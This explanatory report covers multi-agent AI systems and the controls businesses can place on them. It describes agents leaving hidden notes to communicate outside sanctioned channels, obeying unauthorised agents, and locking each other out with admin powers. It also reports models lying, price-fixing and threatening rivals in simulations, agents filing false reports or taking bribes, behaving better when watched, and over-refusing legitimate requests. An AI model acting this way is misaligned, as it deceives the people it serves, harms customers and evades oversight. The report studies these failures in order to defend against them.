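OpenAI trains its models to start sub-agents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in rare cases during training, agents without this tool left notes in shared systems, and other agents found them and replied. This sometimes helped the agents earn rewards, so training reinforced it. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but the more serious kind rose sharply. OpenAI believes the agents were generalising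 from teamwork they had learned legitimately.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also mentions that agents might learn to seek each other out because doing so is generally useful for earning rewards. That would be more worrying, because limiting teamwork training would not prevent it. Teamwork training may also encourage agents to write short messages that people find hard to follow.

Rewarding each agent for its own contribution might reduce deference to the group, but it gives agents a reason to let others do the work, exaggerate what they did or hide their methods so that no other agent can take the credit. The Cooperative AI Foundation predicts this but cites no incident. The prediction is plausible because similar things happen in human teams, but it is not an established finding about AI agents.

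The evidence about competition is better. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run businesses, the model lied, fixed prices, threatened rivals and refused refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. This makes it more likely that the training was the cause, although other changes between versions may have contributed.

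Correcting one of these failures can make another worse. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. This training might have stopped the agent that obeyed the "GO" message. But an agent that ignores other agents may keep following a mistaken instruction, as the agents did when they fought over the Python program. The retailer cannot retrain the models it buys, but it can ask how the developer trained them to work with other agents, and test them together on its own tasks.

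### Signs of conflict and what to add

Before starting any agents, an owner can check their instructions for contradictions by asking whether one outcome could satisfy them all. Three orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, would fail this test. Conflicts between targets are harder to spot because they may appear only when stock or money runs short.

Individual rewards are another warning sign, especially if one agent's score can rise while the company loses money. Messages in places meant for something else are also a warning sign. If the retailer's agents begin to negotiate in the notes field of the order record, the retailer should find out why before deleting the notes. OpenAI erased its agents' board without dealing with the impossible tasks that had led them to look for help, and a new board soon appeared.

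When any of these signs appears, the team needs one authority to settle conflicts. This could be a manager or a fixed rule, but the agents have to know who or what it is and be able to reach it. They can suggest a solution, such as a performance contest, but the authority should choose the test and confirm the result, and approval from another agent should not count.

Agents also need *a duty to stop and ask* when instructions conflict or a task seems impossible. An instruction to stop may not be enough if the scoring rewards continuing. Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and sees a forbidden shortcut with a 10 per cent chance of success. Taking the shortcut has a higher expected score than stopping. If stopping with an accurate explanation scores 0.3, the agent does better to stop, but it would also give up on a difficult task that it had a 25 per cent chance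 of completing honestly. The retailer could reduce this problem by giving the credit only when a check confirms that the task was impossible or the instructions conflicted. OpenAI says it is extending its use of training scores that reward agents for correctly identifying broken tasks.

*Separated permissions* limit the damage when an agent doesn't stop. No agent should be able to change another agent's access, its own limits or the logs of its own actions. The agents rewriting the Python program could lock each other out because they had administrator powers on the machine they shared. The retailer's purchasing agent could propose a large order, but a separate program that no agent can alter would place it only after a manager approves. The hospital coalitions in *Colosseum* suggest that agents that control shared resources need the tightest limits.

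A monitor built on a different model is less likely to fail at the same moment as the agents it watches. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. A monitor running on that model might have accepted the same reasoning. Similarly, Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing when it read the transcripts of the attack.

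The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different model family. However, the second model may be weaker or less familiar with the agents' tools, and different models still make many of the same errors. If developers train agents against a monitor's verdicts, the agents may also learn to hide the behavior it is meant to detect.

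A monitor is of little use unless someone acts on its alerts. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The retailer could adopt a similar rule and hold all new orders while a manager investigates. A false alarm would then delay orders, but the retailer can limit the effect by keeping enough stock to last until the manager responds.

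## Controls that conflicting principals make necessary

When the retailer's own agents conflict, a manager can change their targets or tell one of them to stop. The retailer has no such authority over a supplier's agent that quotes a false delivery date, and that agent may be doing what the supplier wants. More loyal agents would not help, just as they did not help the two firms that each gained by cheating on a deal. The controls have to change what each side gains from its behaviour or limit what it can do.

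Mistakes are also harder to undo. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has made a deal with another organisation or sent it data, the agent's owner cannot reverse this alone. The owner needs the other side's cooperation, a contract or a court, all of which work much more slowly than the agents. Controls that act before a commitment therefore matter more between organisations than inside one company, which can restore an earlier copy of its own records.

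### Deceptive bargaining

A supplier's agent might say that only 300 units are left when the warehouse holds 3,000. Economists call a statement like this *cheap talk*, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. Reid and colleagues describe two further strategies. In "last-mile betrayal", an agent deals honestly until the stakes are high and then cheats. In "policy exploitation", it finds and exploits a weakness in the other agent, such as a habit of raising its offer whenever it is given a deadline.

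A supplier's agent may lie about stock even if the supplier never asked it to. The supplier may have told it to get the best price without mentioning that the company forbids such lies. A human salesperson would probably know the rule, but an agent has only the standards that somebody gives it. The evidence that agents bargain deceptively comes mainly from simulations, so it is unclear how often they do so in real trade.

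Lies do more damage when the listener fails to notice contradictions. Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, without being warned that a scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate, so its claims eventually contradicted the others'. As the scout lied more often, agents running on Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while accuracy fell to 62 per cent for those running on Sonnet models. A buyer with a weaker model could use an ordinary program to compare the reports instead. But this requires a second source, and often only the supplier knows how much stock it has.

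*Proof of claims* can help in that case. The retailer could require a stock count signed by the independent warehouse that holds the goods. If the supplier does not want to reveal its total stock, it could use the cryptographic methods that Reid and colleagues suggest, which certify a claim without revealing the details behind it. The supplier's agent could then prove that the warehouse record shows at least 500 units without giving the full figure. The proof is reliable only if the record is, so it matters who keeps the record and how recent it is.

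A supplier can prove facts, but it cannot prove a bargaining position, such as $12 being the lowest price it would accept, because that depends on what it would do if the retailer refused. Keeping a lowest price secret is also a normal part of bargaining. The retailer's best protection against a bluff about price is an offer from another supplier, provided the suppliers are not colluding.

*Approval before binding commitments* catches some of the deception that proof misses. Reid and colleagues recommend that a person approve irreversible or high-value transactions, and that both agents first set out the agreed terms in a fixed format. The person can then compare the terms with what the agent was supposed to buy. The retailer should apply the approval limit to its total commitments to each supplier over a week, so that nobody can avoid approval by splitting an order.

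Rechecking an agent's permission when it acts, as the retailer does for sub-agents, matters even more when principals' incentives conflict. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its agent spend $20,000 on servers, notices during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager could cancel the purchase, but a buyer in this marketplace has to go through its dispute process.

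*Cancellation periods* give the principals time to find a problem after their agents have agreed. Suppose 2 orders in 100 rest on a false claim that the retailer could expose within a day, and each of these orders would cost it $1,000. A one-day right to cancel is worth an average of $20 per order, less the cost of waiting. But a buyer's agent could use this right as a bargaining trick, reserving stock from three suppliers and then cancelling two of the orders. A cancellation fee would discourage this, but the buyer should not have to pay it when the supplier lied.

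Cancellation does little against last-mile betrayal if the money is already gone. A supplier's agent might earn $100 on each of 20 honest orders and then $10,000 by taking payment for goods it does not have. Its record would be perfect until the last order. The retailer can limit the loss by paying on delivery, or by capping how much it has at risk with any one supplier, however good that supplier's record is.

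### Shared resources

Rival firms' agents often draw on the same limited resource, such as a loading bay, a reservoir or a server with a request limit. GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, gave groups of language models a shared renewable resource in scenarios based on a fishery, a pasture and pollution. Reid and colleagues report that, under neutral instructions, the models in most rounds quickly used up the resource even though a sustainable strategy was available.

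The models in GovSim are now old, but newer ones can still overuse a resource, as they did in Anthropic's job-queue experiment. That experiment had no rules, so it doesn't show whether newer models would keep to a rule they had agreed on.

Even agents that understand the problem may not be able to afford restraint. Suppose five firms' agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes, and whatever is left each month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes remain and the stock recovers fully. Now suppose one agent takes 30 tonnes in the first month. The 30 tonnes left in the lake grow to only 60, and from then on each agent can take just 6 tonnes a month without shrinking the stock further. After six months, the catches in tonnes are:

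| | Greedy agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| All five show restraint | – | 60 each, for all five |
| One agent takes 30 in the first month | 60 | 40 |

The greedy agent's owner gained nothing, since restraint would also have brought in 60 tonnes. But the agent appears to have beaten its rivals by half, so the other owners have reason to copy it to stay in business. If all five agents tried to take 30 tonnes in the first month, they would empty the lake and leave each firm with 20 tonnes and no further income. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint does not work between competitors, because those who hold back lose out to those who do not.

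An *enforced quota*, such as a harbour refusing to unload more than 10 tonnes a month from each firm, removes the incentive to overfish. The quota has to apply to firms rather than agents, or a firm could double its share by running a second agent.

A *price* is more flexible than a strict quota because a firm with an urgent need can still buy extra. Each extra tonne taken in the first month lowers the sustainable catch by 1 tonne a month, so the five firms together lose 5 tonnes over the remaining five months. The firm that took the extra tonne bears 1 tonne of this loss, and the other four firms bear 4. Charging the firm the value of those 4 tonnes would make it bear the full loss.

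However, someone has to estimate the damage, and a wealthy firm might pay the charge to deprive its rivals of the resource. Prices are therefore safer when combined with a limit on total use. For example, the retailer could charge suppliers for early unloading slots but limit each supplier to two a day.

Reid and colleagues also suggest an automatic brake that slows or pauses all use when the total passes a threshold. They would keep the threshold secret so that agents cannot exploit it. Honest users find it hard to plan around a secret limit, so the brake probably works best as an emergency backup to a published quota.

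### Price collusion

Deception and overuse hurt at least some of the firms whose agents are involved, but price collusion usually benefits all of them at their customers' expense. A firm therefore has little reason to look for collusion by its own agent or to stop it.

Pricing software can keep prices high by reacting quickly. Suppose two shops sell the same product and each earns $50 a day at a high price. A shop that cuts its price slightly takes all the customers and earns nearly $100 a day until the other shop matches the cut. If that takes a week, the cut earns about $350 extra. If software does it within an hour, the cut earns about $2 extra, and then both shops earn less than before. Neither shop then has a reason to cut its price, even if the two have never communicated.

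Language-model agents can also fix prices by talking to each other. In Anthropic's pricing game, every seller had the same wholesale cost of 10. The agreement on minimum prices began in the first round, when one agent used the private channel to warn the others that a price war would hurt them all and offered to divide up the market.

Without the private channel, the agents still matched prices through the public listings board. Matching alone does not prove collusion, since sellers of identical goods would also charge the same price under fierce competition, but that price would be close to their cost of 10. An overseer therefore has to compare prices with costs. Reading messages would have exposed the agreement in the private channel, but not the coordination through the listings board.

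Training can also encourage collusion, as it probably did when Claude models fixed prices in Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, which made the model "more susceptible to scammers" and worse at negotiating good deals, according to Anthropic's own account, which Li and Shi quote. A firm that cared only about profit might well prefer the earlier model. Vending-Bench Arena is one of very few multi-agent tests that developers report for new models, as the Cooperative AI Foundation notes, so there is little to compare this result with.

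#### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market is older and does not involve language models. It is the study of German petrol stations that Hammond and colleagues summarise. Their figures come from the first version, which Assad and co-authors released in 2020. The estimates rose in later versions:

| Version | Average rise in margin for adopters | Rise where every station in a small market adopted |
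|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9%, only where stations had competitors | 28% (two stations) |
| 2021 | About 9% | About 38% (two stations) |
| Accepted for publication, 2023 | About 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The figures in the second row are from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021). Those in the third are from an article of the same name by Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study and summarised its accepted version. The main pattern remained in the published version, where Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if every station adopted the software.

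The researchers could not see which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such changes occurred within four weeks. Most of these changes happened in mid-2017, when the software became widely available. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, so the study used adoption across a station's whole brand to help isolate the software's effect.

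Three findings in the 2021 version suggest that the software weakened competition and did not just predict demand better. Average margins did not rise significantly at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two stations, margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the software, which Assad and colleagues interpret as the time it needed to learn. After both adopted, each station was more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to follow its price rises. This evidence is good but indirect. The researchers do not know whether neighbouring stations used the same software, and they say they have no direct evidence of illegal conduct.

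#### Who should watch for collusion

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms. Clark and Ershov explain that firms adopting pricing software independently would not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if prices rose as a result. Firms can therefore profit from the software with little legal risk, and a firm that voluntarily withdrew its pricing agent would give up income that its rivals kept.

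Someone who does not share in the profit needs to do the checking. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing software in simulated markets before firms use it. A tester could cut a simulated rival's price and see whether the software immediately punishes the cut. Clark and Ershov also mention proposals to ban pricing rules that encourage collusion. Regulators could look for such rules in a program's code. A language model's pricing strategy is not written out in code, so testing its behaviour seems more promising. An agent might behave better when its input suggests that someone is watching, so Reid and colleagues recommend repeating a test with different statements about whether monitoring is active.

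Tests before use cannot catch everything, so Reid and colleagues also want marketplaces to monitor prices across all their sellers for increases that happen together. A rise in wholesale costs would produce the same pattern, so the monitor also needs cost data. A marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale may itself gain from high prices, which would make it less than fully independent as a monitor.

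The retailer could be a victim of collusion between its suppliers and could also profit from collusion with rival shops. Its order record would make collusion between suppliers easier, because it lists the price of every order and every agent with a copy can read it. The retailer's own agents needed this openness to work together, but it would give the suppliers' agents the equivalent of Anthropic's listings board. The retailer should therefore ask for sealed offers and let each supplier see only its own orders, even though it would lose a single record that everyone can check.

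### Loyalty and confidentiality

The retailer's purchasing agent has to negotiate with agents that want to know the most it would pay, and it can fail without stating that figure. Li and Shi distinguish several kinds of failure: revealing a secret, giving in to pressure, hinting that the principal is eager to sell, and putting a secret into a document. They also count refusing the principal's reasonable requests as a failure, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

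On the main tasks, the nine models that did well leaked a secret in 12 per cent of runs and refused a legitimate request in 14 per cent. The three that did badly leaked in only 3 per cent but refused in 67 per cent. An overseer who measured only leaks would have chosen the worse group. On tasks the researchers wrote later, the better group leaked in 18 per cent of runs, so even these models do not keep secrets reliably.

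Instructing agents to be loyal had mixed effects. Li and Shi wrote seven loyalty rules, such as treating the other party as an unverified stranger and never making an offer right at the principal's limit. In a single set of runs, the rules cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25 to 12 per cent but raised GPT-5-mini's from 44 to 76 per cent. Agents following the rules sometimes mistook their own principal for the stranger, and refused the principal's request in 9 of 12 test cases. Labelling each message with its sender, which any company can do easily, reduced this to 3 of 12 and still worked when the other party tried to fake the label.

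Li and Shi argue that the trade-off between leaking and over-refusing is a structural limit, because none of their training methods reliably reduced both. Their evidence doesn't establish this. They trained only small models, and whether their best method produced a significant improvement depended on which model judged the results. Tests of agents with several users also show that some models both leak less and over-refuse less than others.

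#### One agent with several users

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* tested 26 models as assistants to several people at once. In one task, the agent guarded information such as a salary database, which some users had permission to see and others tried to obtain by pressure or false claims. Three of the models scored as follows, out of 100:

| Model | Protecting restricted information | Serving authorised users |
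|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |

The first two models show the trade-off, but GLM-5.3 beat Claude Sonnet 5 on both measures. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting information fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation, so a short test would have overstated how well it keeps secrets.

Separating the users does not solve the problem by itself. When the researchers reran the task with one user at a time, all four models served authorised users better, and GPT-5.2 improved by 39 points. But GPT-5.2 leaked information in 32 per cent of conversations when an attacker was the only user, compared with none when legitimate users were also present. The other users' messages may have served as reminders of the rules.

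*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) enforces access rules outside the model. A program first determines what each user may see. A separate copy of the model then answers each user without seeing the others' conversations, and another program blocks any reply that contains restricted information. None of the four models tested with this system leaked anything by the benchmark's measure. A DeepSeek model also served 99 per cent of authorised requests, up from 60 per cent, which suggests that better system design can reduce both leaks and refusals.

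The perfect privacy score is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark counts a leak when a reply contains a listed word or number, and the final program blocks replies that contain those same words or numbers. The program would stop an agent from writing "$12,000" but probably not from hinting that the seller is desperate. The method is therefore well suited to protecting account numbers and customer records, but less suited to negotiation.

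The retailer can protect its highest price more simply by withholding it from the agent. The agent negotiates, and a separate program that holds the figure accepts or rejects each proposed deal. The program should allow only a few attempts, because a supplier's agent could otherwise find the limit by lowering its price a little at a time. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar method for personal data, in which the agent works with placeholders and a program fills in only the details that the recipient is allowed to receive.

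An agent that serves several users must keep their secrets and also handle conflicts between their instructions. In another task from *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly 94 per cent of the time when users agreed and 87 per cent when they conflicted. In each conflict, the agent was supposed to follow the user with more authority. A retailer and a supplier have no such ranking, so they would do better to use separate agents or to agree in advance on the rule that a shared agent must follow.

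### Which controls to keep, change and add

Most of the controls the retailer uses for its own agents remain useful after suppliers connect theirs. But several must then protect against deliberate behaviour as well as mistakes, which often changes how the retailer should set them up.

| Control | With a shared objective | With conflicting principals | Effect of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the whole order against demand, space and cash | Catches errors that each agent missed | Same | Keep |
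| Saved copies of the order record | Undo mistakes | Same, but cannot undo a deal | Keep |
| Structured handoffs | Prevent ambiguous messages | Also leave less room for secret agreements | Changes purpose |
| Checks against a source | Catch misread figures | Catch lies, so the source must be independent of the supplier | Changes purpose |
| Approval of large orders | Catches costly mistakes | Also catches bad deals that an agent was talked into | Changes purpose |
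| Quotas | Prevent accidental overload | Stop one firm from gaining by overuse, so they apply to firms | Changes purpose |
| Shared order record | Keeps all agents informed | Could help suppliers collude, so each sees only its own orders | Changes purpose |
| Proof of claims | Rarely needed | Makes false statements of fact harder | Add |
| Cancellation periods and payment on delivery | Rarely needed | Limit losses from deception | Add |
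| Charges for shared resources | Rarely needed, since the owner can reassign them | Make each firm pay for the harm it causes others | Add |
| Outside monitoring of prices | Not needed | Detects collusion that benefits the firms involved | Add |
| Loyalty tests and secrets kept outside the agent | Rarely needed | Protect the principal's bargaining position | Add |

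## Whether contracts, sanctions and disclosure sustain cooperation

Charges and penalties work only if agents respond to them as the designer expects and whoever applies them does so honestly. Several experiments from 2026 tested both conditions by having language models play *social dilemmas*, games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player has an incentive not to.

### How each mechanism changes the payoffs

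Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use this version of the prisoner's dilemma, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the earlier example of the two firms, both players defect and get 1 instead of 2.

A *contract* changes the payoffs directly, as the side payment between the two self-driving cars did. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 1.50. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1.50, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also earns 1.50, which is more than the 1 from defecting. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does, and the same is true for any payment above 1.

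A *mediator* is a trusted third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A player who defects against a delegator then gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have earned by delegating.

*Repetition* lets players punish each other in later rounds. If there is always an 80 per cent chance of another round, a game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose the other player cooperates until betrayed and then always defects. Cooperating throughout earns 10 on average, while defecting at once earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 7 on average.

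*Reputation* extends this threat to players who keep changing partners, because a new partner can read a player's record and refuse to cooperate. It works only if new partners read the record correctly and act on it.

A *fine* of more than 1 point for defecting also makes cooperation the better choice. But a contract payment moves points from one player to the other, whereas a fine may go to nobody, which reduces the group's total.

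Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repetition and sufficiently detailed reputation records can all sustain cooperation between rational players. However, everyone defecting and rejecting any contract is also stable, so the theory does not predict whether real agents will cooperate.

### Contracts and mediators in practice

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a trust game between an investor and a recipient, and a game in which three players could contribute to a shared pot. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points. For contracts and mediators, every agent proposed a design and the group voted on which to use.

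In the results, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows simulated results as users switch to whichever models earn the most.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | Average after users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including past partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
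| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation worked poorly, partly because the models did not reward a good record. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. If a retailer publishes scores for its suppliers' agents, the agents may therefore still not cooperate.

Contracts raised the total payoff, but the models shared it unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if every model had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and was sometimes too generous. An owner has to check what its own agent earns under a contract as well as whether the contract holds.

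The experiment also enforced every contract automatically. Real firms have to prove that someone broke the contract and then collect the payment, so 0.80 is probably an optimistic estimate.

Contracts that agents negotiate themselves can improve cooperation, according to a summary of *Commitment to Cooperation with Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse and colleagues, 2026) in *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026). But agents can also write bad contracts. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), agents that shared a fishery agreed on rules, which a program then enforced. They often set catch limits well below what the fishery could sustain. When a contract was clearly wasteful, they renegotiated it in only 12 per cent of rounds. When the rate of regrowth was known, agents earned less under enforced contracts than with no contract, but more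 under unenforced agreements than with no contract.

### Agents that report each other

A sanction requires someone to notice violations. The operator of a large marketplace cannot watch every agent, so it might ask agents to report each other. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulated settings (marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and a shared fishery). The researchers made half the agents behave badly, either by training them on unrelated bad examples, such as insecure code and harmful medical advice, or by instructing them to win at all costs, in some cases by abusing the reporting system.

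In the simplest version of the reporting system, any report removed the accused agent for the rest of the game. The agents trained on bad examples began to file false reports against competitors, although that training did not involve reporting. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as badly behaved ones. In the fishery, agents with the same training reported mostly accurately. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the settings differed because removing an agent that overfished left more fish for the others, whereas a marketing agent gained from the removal of any competitor.

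Having a small language model check each report improved results in all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Removing agents whose reports failed the check had less consistent effects. Removal worked best when agents abused the reporting system most heavily, but it also punished honest mistakes, and in one combination it did worse than removing agents at random.

A more reliable method gives each agent a reputation as a reporter:

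(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that passed the check, and f is the number that failed. A new agent starts with a reputation of ⅔, the lowest at which a single report triggers a check.

An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true and false reports. With ten of each, its reputation is still 12/23, or 0.52. Ye and Steinhardt therefore make each false report count for more than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, ten false reports add 165 to the denominator instead of 10, and the agent's reputation falls to 12/178, or 0.07. An agent with two reports of each kind would have a reputation of 0.29, so it could still recover from an early mistake.

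This version ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. But the bad agents did not try to fool the small model that checked the reports, which a real supplier's agent might do.

### When the enforcer can take bribes

In those simulations, the platform had nothing to gain from a wrong decision. Baltaji and Varshney studied enforcers that could gain from one. They ran 4,320 games, with either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 playing every role. Each game had five players and lasted 15 rounds, and the same player led throughout.

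In each round, every player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pool. Each point in the pool paid every player ρ points, where ρ was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the game. The leader could then fine the other members. In some games, players could also offer each other points, and the leader could accept a member's offer and still fine that member. A player's payoff for the round was

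πᵢ = 10 − cᵢ + ρC − (payments made) + (payments received) − fᵢ

where cᵢ is the player's contribution, C is the group's total contribution and fᵢ is the player's fine, which is always zero for the leader. If ρ is 0.5, contributing a point costs the player half a point but makes the group 1.5 points better off.

When the five payoffs are added together, the payments between players cancel out. The group's earnings are therefore

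W = 50 + (5ρ − 1)C − F

where F is the total of all fines. Averaged over the three values of ρ, a group earns 50 points a round if nobody contributes, and 125 if everyone contributes everything and the leader fines nobody.

All the agents had instructions to maximise their own earnings. Some leaders also had to maximise the group's earnings, and others had to put the group first if the two aims conflicted.

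GPT-5.6 Luna leaders were lenient toward members who paid them. Without disclosure, leaders who had only their own earnings to consider fined non-contributors who offered no payment an average of 7.7 points, compared with 1.8 points for those who did. Leaders told to put the group first also fined non-contributors less if they offered a payment, by an average of 0.7 points rather than 2.3. Allowing payments lowered group earnings by 5.5 to 8.4 per cent, depending on the leader's instructions.

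Claude Haiku 5.5 members almost never offered to pay the leader. Yet when payments were possible, groups with self-interested leaders earned 11.5 per cent less, because members contributed less and leaders fined them more. It is unclear why an option that members barely used had this effect.

#### The effects of disclosure

With disclosure switched on, every player could see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines. Baltaji and Varshney tested this in ordinary groups and in groups where a scripted member contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. Average group earnings without and with disclosure were as follows, with an asterisk where the difference was not statistically significant:

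| Model | Leader's instructions | Ordinary group | Group with a paying free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own earnings | 84.7 → 78.5 | 72.2 → 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own and group earnings | 79.7 → 78.5* | 66.7 → 58.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Group first | 91.8 → 90.0* | 74.7 → 72.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own earnings | 73.7 → 76.5* | 60.7 → 58.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own and group earnings | 72.4 → 73.0* | 60.2 → 56.5 |
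| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Group first | 63.2 → 69.0 | 61.5 → 56.2 |

In ordinary groups, the effect seems to have depended on how members and leaders were already behaving. Where self-interested GPT-5.6 Luna leaders took bribes, members could see others pay a bribe and avoid a fine, and members' contributions fell by 22 per cent. In Claude Haiku 5.5 groups whose leaders put the group first, there was almost no bribery to copy, and members' contributions rose from 1.9 to 2.8 points.

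Average earnings fell in all six cases when the group included a scripted free rider that paid the leader and contributed nothing. The GPT-5.6 Luna members could now see that one point to the leader might replace a much larger contribution, and under self-interested leaders they cut their contributions from 6.3 to 3.2 points. The Claude Haiku 5.5 members did not start bribing the leader, but under two of the three kinds of leader they contributed less after seeing the free rider give nothing round after round. Fining the free rider could not help, because its behaviour was scripted and never changed.

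Disclosure may have failed mainly because members could see that a leader was corrupt but could not overrule or replace it. The experiment revealed members' contributions and the leader's decisions together, so it is unclear which disclosure caused the harm. A company might do better to show the enforcer's decisions to an auditor who can reverse them, although Baltaji and Varshney did not test this.

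### Corruption under different structures

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) compares agents under three simplified systems of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal, which are not models of real countries. The agents played bodies such as a treasury or a parliament. A separate language model judged whether each run included corruption, such as abuse of authority or an exchange of favours.

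GPT-5 mini was corrupt in 75 per cent of runs under the communist system, 30 per cent under the socialist one and 42 per cent under the federal one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 10, 0 and 60 per cent. One small Qwen model was corrupt in every run under all three systems.

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt under any structure. Their results support a weaker claim, because the communist system was the worst for GPT-5 mini and the federal one was the worst for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A structure that restrains one model may therefore not restrain another. Judging by the percentages, each combination of model and structure also appears to have been run only about ten times.

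The socialist system, which divided authority and used collective oversight, had the lowest or joint-lowest rate for five of the six models. This is some evidence for dividing an enforcer's powers, but the systems differed in several ways.

### Whether agents must also care about others

Every mechanism so far depends on someone writing a suitable rule, which Huang and colleagues argue is often impossible. Suppose careful packing costs a supplier $20 per pallet and saves the retailer $50 in damage, but the damage appears too late for anyone to prove who caused it. A contract then cannot penalise careless packing, so a self-interested agent packs carelessly and the two firms together are $30 worse off per pallet.

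Huang and colleagues propose *prosocial* agents, which also give weight to the total. Such an agent maximises

V = u + λW

where u is its own payoff, W is everyone's total payoff and λ is the weight it gives to that total. Careful packing lowers u by 20 and raises W by 30, so the agent packs carefully if 30λ is more than 20, or λ is more than ⅔.

Their main theorem states that for any mechanism M that the designer could use,

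E[W* − W(M)] > 0

W* is the highest possible total welfare in each situation, and W(M) is the highest total welfare that self-interested agents can reach in equilibrium under mechanism M. On average, then, some welfare is always lost.

The theorem assumes that, under any mechanism, self-interested agents sometimes face situations in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. The result follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the dispute is about how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues accept that it fails when a contract can cover everything relevant, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, but they consider complete contracts unrealistic. That seems right for hidden packing quality but less so for a standard part that the retailer can inspect on arrival. The theorem also does not show that the loss is large enough to matter.

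To measure the loss, they had five models play a prisoner's dilemma in which a contract could require cooperation but not effort. The percentages of games that ended in the best joint outcome were:

| | Told to be selfish | Neither instruction | Told to maximise the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 9 | 99.5 |
| Unenforced agreement | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Enforced contract | 39 | 87 | 99.9 |

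Consistent with the theory, enforced contracts left a gap of about 60 points between selfish and prosocial agents, and the gap shrank to 16 points when a contract could cover everything. The smaller gap was not statistically significant.

But the results in the middle column are more encouraging for contracts than the paper's title suggests. Agents given neither instruction usually reached the best outcome once they had an agreement, even an unenforced one. A business that tells its agent to get the best deal at any cost may make it behave more like the agents in the first column.

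The main objection to relying on prosocial agents is that one party cannot make another use them. Tewolde and colleagues point out that prosocial instructions and training depend on other users and developers choosing to adopt them. The retailer cannot read the instructions a supplier gives its agent, and the supplier could change them after a test. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even one selfish agent can make a group collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code for a prosocial setting, but a supplier may not want to reveal its code. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes evaluating agents for properties that lead to good outcomes.

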